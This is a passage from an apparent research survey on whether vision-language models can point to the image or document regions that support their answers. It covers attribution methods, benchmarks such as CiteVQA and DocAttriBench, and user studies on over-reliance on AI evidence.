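| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

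The logit lens is close to random on attributes, comparisons and relations, as expected from the argument about fixed entries. Middle-layer similarity does clearly better on attributes and comparisons, but on relations it is only slightly better than the answer's own probability, which needs no region. The gains from middle-layer similarity were smaller on a second model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, where the answer's probability did better on counting, environment and text in the image, and the two methods tied on relations.

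Counting fails because a patch that shows a car doesn't resemble the word "two". For a photograph of people, the answers "3" and "2" highlighted nearly the same patches, with top scores of 0.891 and 0.892.

Phukan and colleagues plotted the regions' precision (how much of the model's region lies inside the one people marked) against their recall (how much of the marked region it covers) on VizWiz photographs and TextVQA-X, a dataset of questions about text in images. The heatmaps from middle-layer vectors beat those from the logit lens on both datasets. The best-box search often had higher precision than the heatmap could reach at any threshold, but lower recall. For a question about an object's color, for example, it may box only a small spot of that color on the object. They accept the lower recall because users mainly need to know roughly where to look, which is a sensible goal for supporting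 evidence.

They also want the region to represent the visual basis of the answer faithfully, and cosine similarity can't establish that. The method finds the part of the image that best matches the answer, whether or not the answer came from there. If the model guesses "72" and the display reads 72, the vectors for the answer and the display may well be similar anyway. So although the vectors come from inside the model, the region isn't necessarily a record of its reasoning.

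### Hiding part of the image

The direct way to test whether an answer depends on a region is to hide the region and see whether the answer changes. De Grandis and colleagues do this for document pages with MAPPET, the method they used to build DocAttriBench. MAPPET covers one layout element at a time and measures how much the answer's probability drops.

The measure is based on perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text probable. For an answer of N tokens,

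perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

where each p is the probability of one token, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The score of a region is

score = log perplexity with the region hidden − log perplexity with the region shown

Since the logarithm cancels the exponential, the score is simply the average drop in log-probability per token.

Take an answer with two tokens. With the whole page visible, the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. With a certain table hidden, these fall to 0.2 and 0.5. Using natural logarithms:

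- Table shown: −(log 0.8 + log 0.9) / 2 = (0.223 + 0.105) / 2 = 0.164
- Table hidden: −(log 0.2 + log 0.5) / 2 = (1.609 + 0.693) / 2 = 1.151
- Score: 1.151 − 0.164 = 0.987, or about 0.99

A score of 0.99 means that hiding the table made the answer's tokens about 2.7 times less probable on average. A region that doesn't matter scores near 0, and the score is negative if hiding the region makes the answer more probable.

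MAPPET assigns the answer to the highest-scoring element if its score is above 0.1 and beats the second-highest score by 0.1. The first condition is lenient, since a score of 0.1 means that the typical token's probability drops by only about 10 percent.

Masking measures dependence, but De Grandis and colleagues score the dataset's reference answer, which may not be the answer the model would have given. The scores show which element makes the reference answer probable for the scoring model. To explain an answer to a user, a system would have to score the answer the user received, using the model that produced it.

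Covering part of a page also creates an unusual image, which may itself affect the model's answer. In De Grandis and colleagues' tests, hiding a random area of the same size also lowered the answer's probability, though by much less. Changing the content is a cleaner test where it is possible. If someone edits the thermostat's display to read 68 and the model answers "68", the model must have read the number.

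### When the fact appears twice

Masking has a serious weakness for documents because it can miss evidence that appears more than once. If a report gives the same number in a table and a paragraph, hiding the table might lower the two token probabilities only from 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.78 and 0.89, because the paragraph is still visible. The table's score would be about 0.02. Hiding only the paragraph would have the same small effect, so both elements would score near zero even though the answer depends entirely on the number they share. Hiding both might lower the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, for a joint score of 0.99.

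No element reaches MAPPET's threshold of 0.1, so a system that chose regions by this rule would show the user none at all.

Hiding elements in groups would reveal the dependence, but the number of groups grows fast. A page with 20 elements has 190 pairs and over a million combinations. *ContextCite* tests only a sample of them. It removes a random half or so of the passages, records the probability of the answer, repeats this a few dozen times, and fits a linear model that gives each passage a weight. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences. When a fact appears twice, both copies are missing in about a quarter of the trials, so each copy should get roughly half the credit instead of none.

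A simpler remedy is to show a region alone as well as hiding it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use this idea to evaluate attribution methods for text. They compare accuracy in four conditions: with all the passages, with none, with only the top-ranked ones, and with the top-ranked ones removed. For a single answer and a single region, the same comparison could use the answer's probability P:

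sufficiency = (P with only the region − P with nothing) / (P with everything − P with nothing)

necessity = (P with everything − P without the region) / (P with everything − P with nothing)

In the example, the probability of the whole answer is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with everything visible, 0.78 × 0.89 = 0.694 without the table, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 with both copies hidden. The last value can stand in for the probability with nothing visible. If the table alone gives 0.70, its sufficiency is 0.97 and its necessity is 0.04, and this combination of high sufficiency and low necessity indicates that the fact appears more than once.

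The second copy can also be in the model's memory, which nobody can mask. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a software manual that correctly lists a command as working in version 1 of a program. If the model already learned this in training, removing the passage changes nothing, so it scores near zero.

Trinh and colleagues ranked passages by their attribution scores for a base model, then for the same model after further training on overlapping material. For Llama 3 8B, the two rankings agreed only weakly under all four attribution methods they tried, at 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They count this as a failure of the methods because the passages contain the same facts as before.

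If the answer stays the same without the manual, though, the manual didn't determine it, and a score near zero is correct by the definition of causal evidence. But an irrelevant passage gets the same score. A user checking which version the command works in needs the manual's sentence, and a system that displayed only high-scoring passages would leave it out.

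## The case that showing evidence can persuade without helping people judge

Researchers disagree about whether a region must show what the model used, but most assume that a good region helps people judge answers. Skeptics doubt this, citing experiments where people see an AI's advice on a case and then decide for themselves. In many of these, an explanation or other supporting material made people accept the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Researchers call this acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance.

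Evidence helps people judge answers if it leads them to accept more of the right ones, fewer of the wrong ones, or both. If it raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, it has only persuaded them. Skeptics see three ways this could happen when a model points to an image region: people may take the mere presence of evidence as a sign of reliability, the region may be right while the answer read from it is wrong, and people may not look at the region.

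### How people use AI advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by about 0.23 (both figures are Hedges' g). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

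The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That is a problem for region citations, since people often ask a model because they can't easily answer the question themselves.

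*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyze 420 newer papers on generative AI. It found the same pattern, with people and AI together gaining 0.53 over people alone and losing 0.35 against the better of people or AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. But that comparison was exploratory, and it can't show that people judged the advice better, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores.

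In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which made blind trust less rewarding. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the AI scored 84. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer scored 88.

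Although average accuracy was flat, explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and the law questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, so they may have learned to be careful.

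### Evidence as a sign of reliability

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw no citations, some saw one per answer, and others saw five. For part of the group, the citations came at random from other people's questions.

People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. These results measure reported trust, not decisions, and participants who noticed that a link was irrelevant seem to have discounted it. Still, a citation apparently raises trust somewhat before anyone reads the source, and a neat box on a photograph could do the same.

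A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), measured decisions. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had independently determined the correct answers. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

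GPT-5.1 had assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. All participants saw the verdict based on both as the AI's advice, but only half also saw the separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. Within each half, half saw written explanations as well. This 2 by 2 design gave four groups of 60.

Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether the two separate assessments agreed or disagreed. People therefore couldn't use agreement to judge whether the advice was correct. The researchers expected the separate assessments to help most when they disagreed, because a visible conflict would make people look harder at the car.

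The opposite happened. The table shows how often participants followed correct advice and how often they overrode wrong advice.

| Separate assessments | Visible to participants | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Visible disagreement changed almost nothing.

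Accuracy on the listings with agreement still rose, which shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of judgment. With advice that is right 75 percent of the time:

- Assessments hidden: 0.75 × 70.8 + 0.25 × 37.5 = 62.5 percent correct
- Assessments visible: 0.75 × 80.0 + 0.25 × 25.0 = 66.3 percent correct

If the advice had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have fallen from about 54 percent to 52.5 percent. With the actual advice, someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75 percent, well above any of the four groups.

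Across all listings, the separate assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while written explanations produced a significant gain of 2.9 points. With explanations, people followed correct advice more often (74.6 percent of the time, up from 69.9) and overrode wrong advice about as often as before (37.7 percent, compared with 40.0). The data aren't enough to establish that explanations affected responses to correct and wrong advice differently, although this pattern looks better.

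The participants' trust in agreement was understandable, because agreement between two sources is often good evidence. The experiment removed its value without telling them, and they got no feedback that would have shown them this. The listings included only eight wrong verdicts with agreement and eight with disagreement, so a few unusual cars could have influenced the results.

The experiment bears on region citations only by analogy, because participants saw separate verdicts and no regions. A box around a dented door would give a buyer something to check, which a verdict of "reasonable" from the photographs does not. But one model produced both assessments in the experiment, so their agreement was weaker support than it looked. Similarly, when a model answers "72" and boxes the thermostat's display, the answer and the box come from the same model. A user who thinks "it found the display,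 so it must have read it" is treating the box as independent evidence for the answer.

### Right evidence, wrong answer

Suppose a model draws a box around the total on a receipt and reports $63.50, but the printed total is $68.50. The box is in the right place, so a user who checks only its location will accept the wrong number, perhaps with more confidence than if there had been no box.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) came across a text version of this problem in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with a chatbot's answers, some deliberately wrong. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The chatbot answered yes, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put Brazil's share at about half.

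Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. So some readers noticed the contradiction, but most accepted an answer that the explanation refuted.

Evidence can also be accurate but incomplete. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, the AI wrongly calls a review positive and highlights a sentence that is full of praise. A reader could easily stop there and miss the negative ending.

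### Whether people look

In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations for just 9.8 percent of the answers that had any, even though a check meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. Kim and colleagues found that 189 of their 308 participants never opened a source. When people did open one, they gave the correct answer 60.1 percent of the time, against 49.2 percent when they didn't, and took about twice as long. (People chose whether to click, so the clickers may simply have been more careful.)

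More people will see a box on an image than evidence they have to click to open. But noticing a box around a total takes less effort than reading the total and comparing it with the model's answer, and only the comparison would catch a mistake.

### The reply: evidence that lets people check

The experiment by Kim and colleagues also contains some of the best evidence against the skeptics. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot.

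| What came with the answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as better judgment would. The sources were relevant and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one could find the contradiction. Similarly, in the receipt example, a correct region beside a wrong answer can mislead someone who only glances at it, but a careful reader can use it to catch the error.

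*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Its main example is an AI's answer that a maze has a way through. A person who doubts this would have to solve the maze to check it. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are slow to find but fast to check.

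Most explanations in the experiments instead showed which features had influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending, which doesn't tell anyone whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, people with AI help beat both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they didn't, and in the remaining three they did, but they performed just as well without the explanation. The pattern fits the theory well, although five cases are not many, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when the results were already public.

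Their example of a highlight that does allow checking resembles a region citation. An AI asked where Albert Einstein was born answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, so the reader can settle the question by reading that sentence. They argue that for a single decision like this, faithfulness matters much less than whether the reader can verify the answer.

### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

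In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when the evidence is easy to reach. They asked 208 people to evaluate eight claims each. For each claim, participants were given an AI's verdict of true or false, its stated certainty, and two documents that opened on the same screen. Two thirds of them also saw a written explanation. Everyone chose, for each claim, either to use the AI's verdict or to ask for more research.

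In this study, about 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants said they had relied on the documents in 68 percent of their decisions, more than on anything else. They also compared the explanations with the documents and became suspicious when the two didn't match. Unlike in many earlier studies, explanations did not significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Sun (2026) warns that unfaithful explanations can still be persuasive. They are less dangerous when readers can compare them with the evidence.

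This is encouraging for region citations, which also put the evidence next to the answer, but it isn't proof. Participants still used the AI's verdict 35.7 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73.4 percent when it was right. Everyone had access to the documents, so the result doesn't show how much worse they would have done without them. Participants were also told to decide whether to rely on the AI, which is a strong hint to be careful.

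People who saw a written explanation were still less likely to open all the documents (55 to 57 percent did, compared with 83 percent of those without one). Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

### What the reply requires of a region

Fok and Weld's argument applies to image regions only if a reader can tell that an answer is wrong by comparing it with the region. A reader can do this with the receipt if the box includes every digit and the print is legible, but most patients cannot do it with a shadow on an X-ray.

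The region also has to contain everything that the answer depends on. In a variation on the maze, the AI names the nearest of three exits and draws the path to it. Fok and Weld expect this to help little, because the reader can't compare that path with the paths to the other two exits. Likewise, if a model says that the soup is the cheapest dish on a menu, a box around its price lets the reader check that price, but the reader needs to see all the prices to check that it is the lowest.

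Comparing the answer with the region must also be easier than answering the question unaided, and the reader has to actually do it. Someone who has already read the answer may see what they expect. In a study with five people, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, saw signs that participants fixed on a chatbot's answer before weighing the evidence, so they designed a system that shows the evidence first. With an image region, that would mean letting the user read the boxed total on a receipt before showing the model's number.

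Even a region that meets these conditions is better for confirming right answers than for exposing wrong ones, because an answer the region doesn't support could still be right. If the path shown runs through a wall, the maze may still have a solution, and if the box is around the wrong part of a contract, the stated penalty may still be correct.

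## Do models point to the right place?

Models often answer correctly but point to a region that doesn't support the answer. Ma and colleagues call this attribution hallucination and built CiteVQA to measure it. In one example, the question is what a technical lead and a programmer would cost per hour in each of a contract's five optional extra years. GPT-5.4 listed all ten rates correctly, starting with $170, but boxed a different price table, which gives $145 for the first year. A reader who checked the answer against the box would wrongly reject it.

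### How CiteVQA works

CiteVQA (May 2026) has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese. About half the questions come with one document and the rest with several. Ma and colleagues built the dataset mostly with AI models. One model grouped related layout elements, and models then wrote questions about them from templates based on real questions. The team dropped every question that a strong model could answer without the documents.

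They then hid the collected elements from a strong model, one at a time, and counted an element as key evidence if the model could no longer answer without it. Each question has about 1.6 key elements on average.

The tested models had to box whole elements, such as a complete table and not just one row. Ma and colleagues scored each response in three ways:

- Recall is the share of the key elements that the model boxed with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5.
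- Relevance is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how well the boxed content supports the answer.
- The answer rating, also from 0 to 5, is the judge's view of how well the answer matches the reference answer.

Strict attributed accuracy (SAA) turns these into a pass or a fail:

SAA = 1 if answer rating ≥ 4 and (recall ≥ 0.6 or relevance ≥ 4), otherwise 0

A correct answer can pass on either box overlap or relevance. Passing on overlap requires the model to match the key element if there is only one, both if there are two, and at least two if there are three. Passing on relevance only requires the judge to accept the region as relevant. The relevance test gives credit for a region that supports the answer but isn't on the list of key elements, and for a box of the wrong size that still contains what the reader needs.

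The relevance method is closer to measuring what matters to a reader, but it depends on the judge. When human experts rated 200 samples, their average relevance ratings were within 0.2 points of the judge's. That is reassuring, but the experts and the judge could still disagree about individual responses, and each pass or fail depends on the rating of a single response.

### The scores

The table shows some of the results from May 2026. The answer rating is rescaled to a maximum of 100, and the other columns are percentages.

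| Model | Answer rating | Key pages cited | Key elements boxed (recall) | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

A model can answer well and still point poorly. Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but passed less than a quarter as often. GPT-5.4 had the highest answer rating of all twenty models but boxed fewer than a third of the key elements, so many of its passes probably came through the relevance route.

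Qwen3-VL-235B had the best SAA of any open model, but it was also the judge. Another open model, Gemma-4-31B, boxed slightly more of the key elements (11.6 percent) and got a slightly lower SAA (20.2). It is therefore unclear which of the two is better, but both are far behind the best commercial models.

Some of that gap comes from the input. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the PDFs directly and gave GPT-5.4 full-size page images, but they had to shrink the pages for the open models. Shrinking hurts pointing much more than answering. When they halved the number of pixels per page, Qwen3-VL-235B's SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer rating fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. But image size can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3.6-Plus had full-size pages and still did badly.

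Ma and colleagues sorted the SAA failures by cause and found that imprecise boxes around the right element accounted for only 1 to 5 percent. Wrong pages and wrong elements together accounted for 35 to 52 percent, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. Among the failures with correct answers, imprecise boxes accounted for at most about 13 percent.

The sorting was also lenient, since a box counted as imprecise rather than wrong if it contained the key element or lay mostly inside it. So in most cases where the answer was correct but the box failed, the reader would be looking at the wrong paragraph or page, and a looser overlap threshold wouldn't change that.

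### How often correct answers come with bad evidence

Subtracting SAA from the answer rating does not give the rate of attribution hallucination, because the answer rating is an average and SAA is a pass rate. The difference for GPT-5.4, 87.1 − 59.0 = 28.1 points, therefore has no clear meaning. For example, ten answers rated 4 have a rescaled average of 80, and all ten count as correct. Eight answers rated 5 and two rated 0 have the same average, but only eight of them count as correct.

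The attribution hallucination rate is the share of correct answers that fail the evidence test:

rate = 1 − SAA / share of answers that are correct

The CiteVQA paper doesn't report this rate, but Liu and colleagues do in a partial re-run from July 2026. They used 719 of the single-document questions and a different judge, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table. For the open model Qwen3.5-27B, 16.1 percent of all responses passed and 82.1 percent of correct answers failed the evidence test. The other 17.9 percent of correct answers are the ones that passed, so

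share of correct answers = 16.1 / 0.179 ≈ 90 percent

The model answered about 90 of 100 questions correctly, but about 74 of those 90 answers came without adequate evidence. Across the six open models in the re-run, 82 to 97 percent of correct answers lacked adequate evidence. Liu and colleagues argue that much of this problem comes from making the models write coordinates.

The rate also includes correct answers with no box. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B produced a readable box in only 33 percent of its responses. A missing box is a much smaller problem for readers than a wrong one, because it can't mislead them. Qwen3.5-27B produced a box in 87 percent of responses, so most of its failures were wrong boxes.

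We can estimate how often the commercial models in the original test pointed to the wrong place when their answers were correct. The rate is at most 24 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4, which is what it would be if all of their answers had been correct. For Qwen3.5-27B in the re-run, the share of correct answers (90 percent) was close to the average answer rating (91.8). If the same holds for the commercial models, the rates are about 12 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32 percent for GPT-5.4.

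### Pointing on a single page

Finding the right page is a large part of the task in CiteVQA. De Grandis and colleagues removed that part in DocAttriBench (September 2026), where each of the 10,535 test questions comes with a single page and one labeled element. They tested sixteen open models, including VISA, a model trained to box evidence. Their F1 score for boxes uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 to count a box as correct and penalizes missing and extra boxes.

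Most models were bad at pointing to the right place, even on a single page. Of the models not trained for the task, only Qwen3-VL-32B scored above 35 percent on any of the seven test sets. It did so on four and averaged 40 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 15 percent, although its answers were about 60 percent accurate. De Grandis and colleagues didn't test any of the commercial models that lead on CiteVQA, so these results are weak evidence about the best systems.

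De Grandis and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on DocAttriBench's training set, which took 24 hours on two GPUs. The average share of questions with both a correct answer and a correct box rose from 3–9 percent to 33–37 percent. The much larger Qwen3-VL-32B reached 25 percent without this training.

The same method labeled the training and test questions, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns in its labels, such as the usual size of an element. But the fine-tuned models also did well on two of the three test sets whose sources weren't in the training data, with F1 scores of 60 to 69 percent. On the third, which consists of web pages, they scored only 31 to 40 percent.

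### Photographs, and questions with nothing to point to

*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,157 questions about photographs and diagrams, and uses pixel masks to mark the evidence. People checked every question, answer and mask. The pictures include street scenes, robot arms, science diagrams and geometry problems. For 314 of the questions there is no valid evidence, usually because the question is about something that isn't in the picture. The correct response to these is to say so and mark nothing.

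The score for each question is a geometric mean:

score = √(max(A, 0.1) × max(M, 0.1))

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To calculate M, pair each of the model's masks with a reference mask, add up the IoUs of the pairs, and divide by the number of masks in the larger set. Suppose a picture has five coins, and the model says "five" but marks only four of them, each with an IoU of 0.9. Then M = (4 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.72, and the score is √0.72 ≈ 0.85.

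A correct answer with a useless mask scores √0.1 = 0.32, and so does a wrong answer with a perfect mask, but the two cases are very different for a reader. In one VISTAQA example, several models marked the right blue vehicle but said it was to the right of a truck when it was ahead of the truck. Anyone looking at the mask could catch that mistake. SAA has the same limitation, since a wrong answer fails however good its evidence is. These scores measure how often a system gets everything right, which isn't quite the same as how well it lets people check its answers.

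The best system in May 2026 combined GPT-5.4 with SAM3, a model that draws masks from text prompts or boxes, and scored 45.5 out of 100. Gemini 3 with SAM3 answered the most questions correctly (62 percent) but scored only 39.6. On questions with evidence, its masks had an average M of just 0.14. On questions without evidence, it left the mask empty 92 percent of the time but identified the problem in its answer only 41 percent of the time. It probably returned an empty mask very often, whether or not there was something to mark, so users can learn little from an empty mask.

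In November 2026, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Ungroundable*, reached 54.7 with a chain of open models:

1. Qwen3.6-27B answers the question and boxes its evidence.
2. SAM3 turns the boxes into masks.
3. Qwen3-VL-8B looks at the image and the question, but not at the answer, and names anything that the question assumes and the image lacks.
4. If a yes-or-no question confirms that the thing is missing, the system replaces the answer with "There is no X in the image" and removes the masks.

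(A further step that corrected counts slightly lowered the score.)

Most of the improvement came from the questions with no valid evidence, where the score rose from 47.9 with the GPT-5.4 system to 75.2 with the new one. On the other questions, the score rose only from 44.7 to 47.0, and the share of correct answers fell from 69 to 57 percent. The separate check works because models reject false premises less often when they also have to answer the question. Of 150 development questions with a false premise, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 68 when it had to answer and 138 when its only task was to find what was missing.

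The check caught 222 of the 314 VISTAQA questions without evidence, but it also wrongly reported something missing in 110 of the other 843, so about two thirds of its warnings were right. Real users may ask about missing objects much less often. If 50 of 1,000 questions were about missing objects, the same error rates would give about 35 correct warnings and 124 false ones, so only about one warning in five would be right.

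### Newer models

The scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are from May 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Two tests from the fall suggest that pointing has improved, although neither measures whether models point to the evidence for an answer.

*PointerBench* (October 2026) measures whether models can point to a given control on a computer screen. The success rate was 46 percent for GPT-5.4, 78 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83 percent for Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader on CiteVQA, scored 0.2 percent. The test did not convert Gemini's coordinates, so the low score is more likely due to a mismatch of scales than an inability to point.

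*BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models could draw boxes around household and industrial objects from descriptions such as "the biggest mug". Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with an average precision of 72.6 percent over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This measure is demanding, so the best models can now draw accurate boxes around most described objects.

In both tests, the model is given a target to look for. A model that cites evidence must first identify which table or paragraph supports its answer, and choosing the wrong page or element was the main problem in CiteVQA. Better pointing would fix only part of that problem. The CiteVQA scores probably understate what current models can do, but these two tests don't show by how much.

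### What the labels record

CiteVQA and DocAttriBench both create their labels by hiding parts of the page from a model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B for DocAttriBench). This is meant to find the parts that cause that model's answer, but it is usually not the model being tested. The tested model may have taken the same number from a chart or from its training data.

Human checks suggest that the labels work well as supporting evidence. Experts who reviewed 200 CiteVQA samples gave the key evidence an average of 4.91 out of 5. For DocAttriBench, three annotators marked the evidence for 100 examples from each source. On one source, scanned business documents, the labels kept after filtering matched the annotators' 99 percent of the time. When De Grandis and colleagues also counted examples with faulty reference answers as errors, the figure fell to 88 percent for that source and to 75 percent for a set of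 long documents. A difference of a few points between two models on these test sets is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The labels also carry over to other models to some extent. Hiding the labeled element made the reference answer less probable in 99 percent of cases for the model that produced the labels and in 89 percent for InternVL2.5-8B.

But a model can point to the same evidence as annotators without needing that evidence to reach its answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) divided the input for each question into two sets, one of which contained the view that annotators had marked as supporting the answer. When models named a single set as their evidence, they chose the one with that view 97 percent of the time. Yet in about 60 percent of 504 cases, the models gave the same answer with either set alone.

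The labels can also leave out something that a reader needs. Suppose a table lists a company's revenue as 4,200, and a note below it says that amounts are in thousands of dollars. A strong model might guess the unit from the rest of the report and still answer "$4.2 million" with the note hidden. The note would then not count as key evidence, and a box around the table alone would get full recall. A reader who saw only the table couldn't confirm the answer. (CiteVQA treats notes and captions as separate elements, so this could happen.)

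### Does better pointing improve answers?

If models that point better also answered better, developers would have a reason to improve region citations even if users never looked at them. Ma and colleagues found that responses with better evidence tended to have better answers, except among responses with very poor evidence. But differences in question difficulty could alone explain this pattern, since a model is more likely both to answer an easy question correctly and to find the evidence for it.

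Their experiment on narrowing the search is more informative. When four open models received only the pages with the evidence instead of the whole document, their answer ratings rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Ratings rose by 5.0 to 13.4 points when the models received only the right document instead of several. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two smallest models in this experiment, gained the most, from 53.3 to 66.7.

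So difficulty in finding the evidence makes models' answers worse, and a model that searched better would probably answer better. But the researchers did the searching in this experiment. The models didn't get better at pointing, so the result doesn't show that training a model to draw boxes would improve its answers.

*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) found that training models to locate objects doesn't reliably reduce hallucination, as Liu and colleagues note.

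The fine-tuning results from DocAttriBench agree with this. The table gives averages over the seven test sets, in percent.

| Model | Box F1 before | Box F1 after | Answer accuracy before | Answer accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 65.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.9 | 63.9 | 59.2 | 56.1 |

Box F1 rose by about 50 to 55 points, while answer accuracy rose slightly for one model and fell slightly for the other two. Fine-tuning can also change how a model phrases its answers, which might hide a small benefit but probably not a large one.

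The order of the steps may explain why narrowing the search helps and training on boxes doesn't. A box that the model draws after writing its answer can't change that answer. Morini and colleagues marked a box in the input before the model answered, and accuracy went up. The premise check by Ishraq and colleagues also runs before the system settles on its final answer, so it can change what the user is told. It raised answer accuracy on VISTAQA from 59.6 to 61.5 percent, despite all its false alarms.

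## Is the failure one of knowledge or of output format?

When a model answers correctly but draws its box around the wrong table, it may not know where the evidence is, or it may have found the evidence but be bad at writing the location as numbers. Ma and colleagues, who built CiteVQA, call the mismatch a "severe logical fracture" in current systems, which suggests that something is wrong with how the models reason. Liu and colleagues at Aalto University suspected that the number format was the problem, and in July 2026 they tested this by letting models point with words instead.

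If models can't locate the evidence, developers need to make them better at searching for it. If models can locate it but can't output its position, some extra software could make existing models much easier to check.

### Coordinates and quotes

To identify a region by coordinates, a model writes a page number and the corners of a box. CiteVQA prompts models to use a relative scale that runs from 0 to 1,000 along each side of the page.

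Ordinary training suits words better than numbers. It scores each token separately, but *Hi-Token* (2026) notes that equal token errors can move a box by very different amounts. Suppose the correct box runs from 300 to 400 across the page. A single wrong digit in the left edge gives an IoU of 0.99 if the model writes 301, but 0.5 if it writes 200. *Hi-Token* keeps coordinates but writes them with special tokens that encode the axis, decimal place and digit, and adds a training reward for box overlap.

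With quotes, as in the system that Liu and colleagues built, the model copies the words that support its answer and other software finds them on the page, so the model writes no coordinates.

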